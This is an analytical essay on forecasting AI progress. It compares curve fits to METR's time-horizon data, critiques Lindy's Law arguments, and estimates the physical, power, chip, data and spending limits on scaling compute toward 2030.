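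Curves stacked in this way can slow down but never speed up, so the doubling time should lengthen well before growth stops. METR's doubling time has shortened, from 196 days over the whole record to 89 days for models since 2024. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can speed up because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning start from nothing and add to what base models can do. But the theorem leaves out the "1 +", so it doesn't describe the period Ge and colleagues most wanted to explain.

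The second model stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. That exponential reaches about 6.7 hours in July if it starts from GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubles every seven months. Mythos Preview had already passed this by a wide margin in March, even allowing for the change of tasks, so the second model's predicted level was also too low.

Whether growth has flattened since July is harder to check, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic since October 2025 suggests that it hasn't. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to the use of AI in developing new models. METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.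 It cautioned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Progress could therefore plateau on one kind of work while growth continues on another. OpenAI's internal data already show something similar for reliability, since the 80% horizon they imply hardly moved between March and October.

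### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that questioned METR's 80% horizons, also compares several curves on equal terms. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task. It then models ability over time with four different curves. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon. A quadratic bends upwards, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve approaches a ceiling.

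All four fitted the data about equally well, and they gave these dates for longer tasks:

| Path of ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval | Mean date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
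| Saturating | almost never reached | – | almost never reached |

Judging by the dates, a month here seems to mean a calendar month of about 730 hours, more than four times the 167-hour working month. The author chose 125 years because some forecasters use it as the threshold for fully automated coding.

The three paths without a ceiling reach the first threshold within ten months of each other, but the second within two and a half years. Whether progress follows one of these paths or the saturating one matters far more, and the author writes that this judgment rests on the reader's priors because the data can't settle it.

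Under the logistic formula, if the early doubling time was 4.3 months (the reanalysis's central estimate) and the current one is 5.1 months (the top of its interval), the horizon has reached 16% of its ceiling. A ceiling only about six times the present horizon would therefore be consistent with the estimate. The real uncertainty is larger, because 4.3 months is an average over the whole period and a less precise measure of the latest rate.

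A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full record best. The author refitted all four paths to all of METR's published data and again found little difference in fit. The older models add a kink to the trend that no single smooth curve fits well.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the level of the time horizon trend more than its shape. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The one bias the analysis couldn't test would affect the shape. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest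 testers, the recorded times are shorter than a typical expert would need, and the newest models' horizons are too short as well. That could hide an acceleration or exaggerate a slowdown.

### Curves that reach infinity

Some forecasters think that growth is faster than exponential. The extreme version is a hyperbola:

h(t) = A / (t₁ − t)^q

With q = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the next ones take four, two, one and so on, and the formula gives an infinite horizon after 16 months, at time t₁. Growth could follow this path for a while if better AI sped up AI research in proportion to its ability, but the formula is expected to break down at some very high level, before the horizon becomes infinite.

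An early argument for the hyperbola, posted on LessWrong in 2025, relied on a comparison that was unfair in much the same way as the one in Ge and colleagues' paper. The author fitted the hyperbola to METR's horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the horizons. When a reader fitted both curves the same way, the exponential did better on either scale, and the author accepted the correction. The horizon was supposed to become infinite under the hyperbola in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. All three dates have passed, and OpenAI's agents still fail most internal research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

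The four-curve reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a specific date. The estimate of that date stayed almost exactly where the starting assumptions had put it, so the data contained practically no information about when it would be.

A second hyperbolic claim uses a different measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's human testers. People also fail long tasks more often than short ones, so a fixed 50% threshold may hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. On this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. AI would match people on tasks of every length in about 2026 or 2027. In an exchange on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's author argues that this trend is probably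 hyperbolic even if METR's is exponential. A critic expects exponential growth until the last few doublings.

Comparing AI with people is sensible, but this measure can grow enormously with little change in the AI. It is the task length at which the success curves for people and the model cross, and curves with nearly the same slope may cross only at very long tasks. Suppose people succeed half the time on 8-hour tasks, with a slope β of 0.5, and a model succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks. If the model's β is 0.8, the curves cross at about 15 hours. At 0.6 they cross at about 30 hours, and at 0.51 at about 80 years. A tiny change in slope, well within measurement error, could produce most of the growth.

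Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves, including a hyperbola, predicted later data, which is a better test than how well they fit past data. Researchers fitted the curves to the earlier part of each record, predicted the next six months, and repeated this as they added data. On three of four measures, including METR's horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The researchers used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line again means exponential growth. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

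The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training most. The analysis is good evidence of a speed-up around 2024, but it doesn't test for an approaching plateau because none of the eight curves had a ceiling.

### Alexander's argument from duration

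If the data can't show when a trend will end, a forecaster might estimate it from how long the trend has lasted, as Scott Alexander argued in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens. The airspeed record, for example, rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. But he objects when people use this to predict that a particular trend is about to end.

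Alexander gives three examples of predicting too early that a trend would level off. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual energy forecast, repeatedly predicted that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten in countries where they kept falling. The third example is Ge and colleagues' curve. Alexander picked these cases because they failed, so, like Erdil's examples of failed extrapolation, they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

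He says the best approach is to understand the process behind the trend, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

The reasoning behind the rule is that an observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted n years, it will last more than m further years only if the observer has arrived within the first n/(n + m) of its life. The probability of that is n/(n + m), so

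P(ends within m years) = 1 − n/(n + m)

Alexander illustrates the idea with a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago. The formula gives a chance of 1 − 10/70, or 86%, that it will erupt within the next hour. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then

1 − 7/9 ≈ 22%

and there is an even chance that it lasts at least another seven.

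The start date makes a large difference.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning boom, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Speed-up with reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander says that the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape. Both METR's data and Epoch AI's tests suggest that the trend changed in 2024, so the last row may well be the right one under his rule. The 50% would then be the chance of any change within two years, including another acceleration. Someone who thinks that AI research is beginning to speed itself up could accept that figure and still expect faster growth.

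The assumed distribution matters nearly as much. The formula is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what that assumption means for AI. He also describes the rule in two ways that don't agree. He first says that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has already lasted, but under this distribution seven years is the median and the average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. To make the average seven years, the exponent has to be 2:

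1 − (7/9)² ≈ 40%

The median remaining life is then only about three years.

The premise of ignorance is the weakest of the three. Alexander himself applies the rule only to people who distrust detailed forecasts, and notes that forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost. The observer also doesn't arrive at a random time, since people started arguing about the end of this trend only after it had become spectacular.

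The rule also treats every year the same, although each year of exponential growth needs far more resources than the last. If training compute grows fivefold a year, in seven years it would be 5⁷, or about 78,000, times what it is today. Forecasters can estimate whether chips, power and money on that scale could exist, so they don't have to assume ignorance about it.

Alexander concludes that anyone who predicts an early end must either present a model of the process or explain why Lindy's Law doesn't apply. That seems fair, but people who predict continued growth need to justify their confidence too. O'Neill and colleagues' projection that AI will be 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 requires the trend to hold until 2030, about four years after Alexander wrote. Alexander's formula gives that a probability of 7/11, or 64%.

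## Physical limits of computing hardware

Growth on that scale would take more chips, better chips or both. Physics limits how much chips can improve. Some limits follow from the laws of nature and apply to any computer. Others are much closer to what chips can do today but apply only to the way engineers now build them, so a different technology could avoid them.

### Landauer's bound

Erasing a bit releases heat because it merges two possible states into one. A memory cell that held either 0 or 1 ends up at 0, and nothing in the cell shows which it held before. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disordered to make up for this. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum heat:

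E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations on 16-bit numbers per joule, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is 250 million times Landauer's bound for erasing one bit, but each operation erases far more than one bit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a lean circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers needs 300 transistors. The transistor count grows with the square of the bit length, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800, of which perhaps 10% switch in each operation. If each of those 480 switches erases one bit, the bound is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the H100 uses about 500,000 times as much.

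Heat would also make a transistor working at the bound flip at random. Ho and colleagues think reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, which leaves a 5,000- to 50,000-fold gap.

The bound also casts doubt on Dettmers's 2015 estimate that the brain performs 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate, a brain running on 20 watts would have enough energy to erase only six or seven bits per operation.

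Landauer's bound covers only operations that lose information. A reversible computer, which could recover its inputs from its outputs, could in principle use less energy than the bound. Ho and colleagues leave out such machines because they are very hard to build with present technology.

### The ceiling for present chip technology

Nearly all processors today are digital CMOS chips (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor, a way of building switches from pairs of transistors). To estimate how efficient they could become, Ho and colleagues add the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

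energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

N is the number of switches per operation, and each switch has one wire. The other symbols appear in this table, which gives the best and worst values that Ho and colleagues consider plausible for an ideal future chip.

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
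| Wire capacitance per metre, c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The energy used in wires scales with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts that energy 36-fold. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its current would then differ only about fourfold between on and off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

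At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is about half the ceiling at the midpoints, because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total in each draw. Dividing by 16 converts it to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

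The estimate assumes that chips remain digital, represent information by electric charge, lose the energy of each switch as heat and keep memory separate from logic. Some research explores what might replace this technology. For example, *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) calls for specialised AI chips that go beyond digital CMOS. If such a chip succeeded, the 207-fold limit would no longer apply.

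### How long headroom lasts

If a quantity grows by a factor g each year and has headroom H, it reaches the limit when gʸᵉᵃʳˢ = H. Taking logarithms gives

years = ln(H) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts g at 1.4 for energy efficiency, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview from 2026, still gives roughly that rate. With 200-fold headroom,

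ln(200) / ln(1.4) ≈ 16 years

Doubling the headroom to 400-fold adds only two years.

| Limit on energy per 16-bit operation | Headroom over the H100 | Years at 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology | 207-fold | 16 |
| Landauer's bound, 480 erased bits | 500,000-fold | 39 |
| Landauer's bound, one erased bit | 250 million-fold | 57 |

If efficiency keeps growing exponentially, computing hardware will reach its physical limits sooner than most people would guess. At 40% growth a year, a 200-fold improvement takes 16 years, which is around 2038 counting from the H100 in 2022. If efficiency instead rose each year by a fixed 40% of the H100's level, the same improvement would take about 500 years.

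As with the brain estimates, large errors in the ceiling change the date little. Ho and colleagues' one-standard-deviation range of 40- to 1,000-fold covers only 2033 to 2043. According to *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, performs up to 7.2 × 10¹⁷ ordinary 4-bit operations per second on 130 kilowatts. That is about 850 times below the 4-bit ceiling, which leaves room for only 20 years of improvement. This headroom looks four times larger than Ho and colleagues' estimate mainly because they assume that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, and real chips save much less.

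Errors in the growth rate have a larger effect on how long the headroom lasts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that from 2019 to March 2025, energy efficiency grew 1.34-fold a year for 16-bit operations, 1.26-fold for 8-bit operations, and 1.51-fold when each machine used its fastest format. At those rates, 200-fold headroom would last 18, 23 and 13 years, respectively.

The formula also assumes that growth continues without slowing until it stops abruptly. If efficiency follows a logistic curve instead, the date from the formula is the inflection point, so growth would already be slowing by then but would continue afterward.

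### Transistor size, heat and moving data

Other limits could slow the improvement of chips well before they reach that ceiling. *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* (2023), published in the magazine Asterisk, reports an estimate that silicon transistors stop working reliably when their gates, the parts that turn the current on and off, are shorter than 4 or 5 nanometres. The article projects that the industry will reach that point by 2030. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's official roadmap, expected the light-based process that prints circuits to reach its limits around 2029.

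Trade names make chips sound closer to these limits than they are. In a "3-nanometre" process, the gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues cite the 2022 roadmap's forecast that this spacing will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. Even if spacing shrank by the same proportion in both directions, only 1.6 times as many transistors would fit into the same area.

Engineers can also stack transistors in layers, which could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, according to Asterisk. However, stacking makes heat harder to remove. If the number of transistors in the same area doubles, each one must use half the energy to keep the total heat the same. An H100 already draws 700 watts through a chip of about eight square centimetres, and the GB200 rack uses about 1,800 watts per chip, including the rack's other equipment. Stacked memory also has to refresh its data more often when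 it gets hot, which produces more heat.

Engineers avoided one predicted heat problem by switching to FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that gives the gate better control of the current. In the early 2000s, the industry expected current leaking through idle transistors to become the main use of power within the decade. At the leakage rates of older designs, the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would waste 520 watts. With FinFETs, leakage in a chip of that size would be about a hundredth of a watt, according to Ho and colleagues' figures.

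Moving data is harder to avoid. Ho and colleagues list typical energy costs in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes 80 picojoules, enough energy for more than 500 operations. A chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching the next. Training allows this because the model applies the same weights to many tokens at once. When a model answers one user, the chip must read the weights again for each new token. Serving many users at once shares the energy of each read among them.

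Memory has also fallen behind processors in speed. Asterisk reports that over 20 years, chips' calculation speed rose 90,000-fold, while the speed at which they could read main memory rose 30-fold. It calculated that if training runs couldn't spend much longer waiting for memory, compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, a scenario that it said "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040."

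OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was a smaller jump in training compute than earlier generations, so its name is weak evidence of how much compute it used. But training compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, which would pass the 2030 limit in under a year. The calculation behind that limit assumed that total memory speed would follow the trend for a single device, but every added chip brings its own memory. Asterisk itself had listed ways around the problem, including faster stacked memory and FlashAttention, a method that makes a transformer read memory less often.

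### Dettmers's argument that scaling is nearly over

Ten years after his estimate for the brain, Dettmers used limits like these to argue that progress in AI will soon slow. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) concerns artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean AI that can do everything people can, including physical work. The part about hardware goes as follows:

1. Useful computation requires both arithmetic and moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but distance keeps data movement slow, so memory becomes the bottleneck.
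2. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources.
3. Exponentially better GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips behind most AI training) used to supply those resources, so developers got steady progress for costs that grew only linearly.
4. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Gains since then came from features that work only once, such as dedicated matrix-multiplication units, faster memory, and 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. These are now used up, and improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.
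5. Steady progress will therefore need exponentially growing budgets, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

The energy needed to move data supports the first premise, and scaling laws support the second, but the third conflicts with the historical record. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers was already growing exponentially, by 1.92-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their 16-bit performance grew 2.54-fold a year. Better performance per dollar accounted for only about a third of the performance growth on a logarithmic scale. If chips had stopped improving but spending had kept growing at the same rate, performance would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 9.

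Taken literally, the fourth premise is wrong too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per dollar at a fixed 16-bit precision rose 36% a year, or nearly sevenfold over the whole period. The GB200 rack costs $3 million, or about $42,000 per chip, while an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023. Each GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so it provides 1.8 times the performance per dollar, even though the rack's price includes networking and other parts.

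Dettmers's claim would be hard to test if he attributed these gains to his one-off features, because almost any improvement can count as a one-off after the fact. FinFETs were also a one-off, and chips kept improving after them.

His argument is stronger for number formats. Formats have halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve only twice more, to a single bit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that performance per dollar grew 51% a year when each machine used its fastest format, compared with 36% at a fixed 16 bits. If formats stopped getting shorter, most of that growth would therefore remain. Epoch AI similarly found, in its database of AI chips, that raw speed rose about 20% a year, excluding gains from special matrix units and shorter numbers.

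Dettmers's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it could still come true. So far, the evidence from 2026 is against an early plateau. Energy efficiency was still improving by about 40% a year, and the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as fast between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as it had before. Developers were also still scaling up. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year.

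### Fu's reply

Dan Fu is a computer scientist who leads work on kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he replied that AI systems are far from fully using their hardware. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% of the operations their chips could theoretically perform, a measure known as model FLOP utilisation. When models answer users, the figure is often below 10%. Fu also argued that current models lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older chips, and that the effects of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips were not yet visible.

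The 20% figure depends on how one measures a chip's maximum. A recalculation published on BestHub, a site for technical articles, puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 36%. Both figures may be right, because DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. Its chips can process these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so 36% of the 16-bit maximum is 18% of the 8-bit maximum.

Low utilisation has continued at very large scale. Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization*, which relays a report by The Information, says that xAI was getting 11% utilisation from about 550,000 GPUs because of problems with networks, scheduling and coordination. It compares this to running 60,000 GPUs, but the comparison assumes 100% utilisation of those GPUs, which nobody achieves. The report supports Fu's claim that there is unused capacity, but also suggests that this capacity gets harder to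 use as clusters grow.

Some of the waste is deliberate. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* gives the example of a company that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million. The company may sensibly choose the faster run, because falling behind competitors could cost it more than the $90 million it would save by waiting.

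The room for improvement that Fu identified is also limited. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 20% can yield at most a fivefold gain. Asterisk put the best observed rate on an earlier Nvidia chip at about 60%, and reaching that would yield a threefold gain. Fu expected a further gain from training with 4-bit numbers, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that this now works at close to 16-bit accuracy. Four bits can encode only 16 values, so the method relies on scale factors that adjust those values to fit the data. Fu was right that this gain was available, but it is also the last item on Dettmers's list of one-off features.

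Together AI's summary speaks of "the next order of magnitude in performance". If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold gain covers

ln(10) / ln(3.6) ≈ 1.8 years

That is close to Dettmers's "one, maybe two more years". They therefore disagree less about how much unused capacity remains than about whether chips will keep improving and whether developers will keep buying more of them.

The lag that Fu describes delays the effect of hardware limits on models without raising the limits themselves. If models reflect chips that companies installed a year or two earlier, models could keep improving for that long after chips stopped improving. Strong models in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about whether the newest hardware has reached a plateau.

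Fu and Dettmers agreed on more when they debated in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Both recommended using AI agents, and Fu said that agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels. If so, AI could help recover some of the wasted capacity.

### Capability after chips stop improving

A limit on operations per joule or per dollar caps capability only if the number of operations needed for a given ability stops falling. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year and supercomputers grow at the rates measured from 2019 to 2025.

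| What keeps growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithms | 7.6-fold | 4.1 months |
| Spending and algorithms | 5.8-fold | 4.8 months |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

If chips alone stopped improving, growth would slow by about 14% on a logarithmic scale. Growth would slow much more if spending also stopped growing, which could happen sooner if each dollar no longer bought more computation every year. The last row is probably too optimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past improvement in algorithms depended on using more compute.

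Dettmers rules out large gains from algorithms because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal, but he gives no calculation to support this. Even if he is right about the architecture, better training data can still reduce the compute a model needs. He also says that small companies might build the best model by innovating "beyond scale", which would be difficult if little remained to improve.

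Even if chips become very cheap, computation will still cost at least as much as the electricity it uses. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price. If the chip were free, computation would cost about one-eleventh as much. Any further savings would have to come from cheaper electricity or more efficient chips.

The ceiling for present technology still leaves room for enormous training runs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1 billion buys 3.6 × 10¹⁶ joules. On chips at Ho and colleagues' ceiling, running at full utilisation, that would pay for

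3.6 × 10¹⁶ × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

This is about 500,000 times GPT-4's training compute. By Kaplan's scaling law, it would cut the loss roughly in half without any improvement in algorithms. Using that much electricity in a year would take about 1.1 gigawatts of continuous power.

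## Limits of power, chips, data and money

At present rates, chips are more than a decade away from the physical limits of their technology, but electricity could run short much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI put the largest known site at about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026. If the trend continued, one site would need 477 gigawatts by late 2033, as much as all US power stations produced on average in 2023. Long before then, growth would have to wait for new power stations.

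AI could grow this fast because it began as a small customer of large industries. In 2024, Nvidia's H100 chips needed only about 5% of the capacity that their manufacturer, TSMC, had for that generation of chips. A small customer can grow by taking a larger share of what suppliers already produce, but once its share is large it can grow only as fast as they do. If demand grows g-fold a year, supply grows u-fold, and demand now takes a share s of supply, then demand catches up with supply after

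years = ln(1/s) / ln(g/u)

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year, and each dollar buys about a third more computation every year, so its compute may be growing fourfold. Suppose that all three companies grow at this rate and that the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, as new capacity does. Starting from 25%, they would be using everything after

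ln(4) / ln(4/2.5) ≈ 3 years

That is around 2028. Other companies need chips too, so the three would have to slow down before then.

### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade, which would take them to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. For each of four constraints, the researchers projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and calculated the largest run that share would allow.

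| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The calculation for power starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, shorter number formats to double that, and training to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed 24-fold:

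27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts

US data centres could draw about 40 gigawatts in 2024, and utilities' plans implied up to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one training run, it would have 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run needed. This estimate was highly uncertain, with a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

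Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times the largest known training set. Under the Chinchilla law, model size should grow in proportion to training data, so 30 times the text supports a model 30 times larger and 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the usable data, which would raise the supported compute roughly tenfold.

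Communication delay limits the size of a training run because a model must finish learning from one batch of text before it starts on the next. Data centres spread across the United States would need about 110 milliseconds to exchange results after each batch, which allows at most 240 million batches in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that allows about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each one.

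A run has to satisfy all four constraints at once, and Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. It did not settle whether anybody would pay for such a run, which it thought would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Each constraint in late 2026

The projections for power now look cautious. AI data centres in North America had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023. By July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. If the ten-month trend continues, the largest site will pass 6 gigawatts around mid-2028.

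Estimates of what training will need have also widened. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, later forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes a projection that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, use 2 million chips and cost $200 billion.

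Electricity is more a problem of time than of cost. The 2024 study estimated that power in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for new power stations. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but connecting a new plant to the US grid had recently taken five years on average, and a long transmission line takes about ten.

Chip production is also ahead of what the 2024 study required. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs nearly 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the supply, the world needs about 100 million. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At 2.5-fold growth a year, the supply would pass 100 million in early 2028. But Epoch AI notes that the growth rate is down from about sixfold in 2023, and it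 may still be falling.

Chips can be scarce today even if supply is on course for 2030, because demand is growing faster than supply. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded what the company could provide. Microsoft had also spent less than analysts expected, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Such shortages lower spending figures even though companies still want to spend.

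Memory is an important part of the shortage. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking chips of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. In 2024, high-bandwidth memory was nearly sold out until 2026. Much of the increase in output came from converting production lines that had been making ordinary DRAM, which can't continue indefinitely. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) said high-bandwidth memory was becoming a binding constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix dominate its production and account for about 70% of the world's DRAM supply.

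Communication delay may matter sooner than the first study suggested. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), found that moving data between chips would start to hold back runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the target for 2030. Much larger batches might avoid this. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027 and the 2030 target in early 2029.

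Nobody outside the companies can check whether training runs are still growing at that rate. If the trend had held, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but the largest that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's. Developers may have trained larger models without publishing the figures, or they may have used their compute for other things.

Data remains the hardest constraint to assess, because models can produce more of it themselves. For tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, a model can generate many solutions and train on those that pass. Epoch AI roughly estimated in 2024 that generating a training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. If so, a shortage of text would double the compute needed for a run, a delay of only six months if training compute grows fourfold a year.

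Part of that idea is now routine, because reinforcement learning trains models on their own attempts. But *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay that predicts natural text will run out around 2029, suggests that such training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. In that case, synthetic data would be a poor substitute for new text.

### How long spending can keep growing

Money could become a limit before any of these. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025. By October, their plans added up to $720 to $740 billion, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. US gross domestic product (GDP) is about $31 trillion, and 5% of that is $1.55 trillion. At 77% growth a year, the four firms reach it after

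ln(1,550 / 725) / ln(1.77) ≈ 1.3 years

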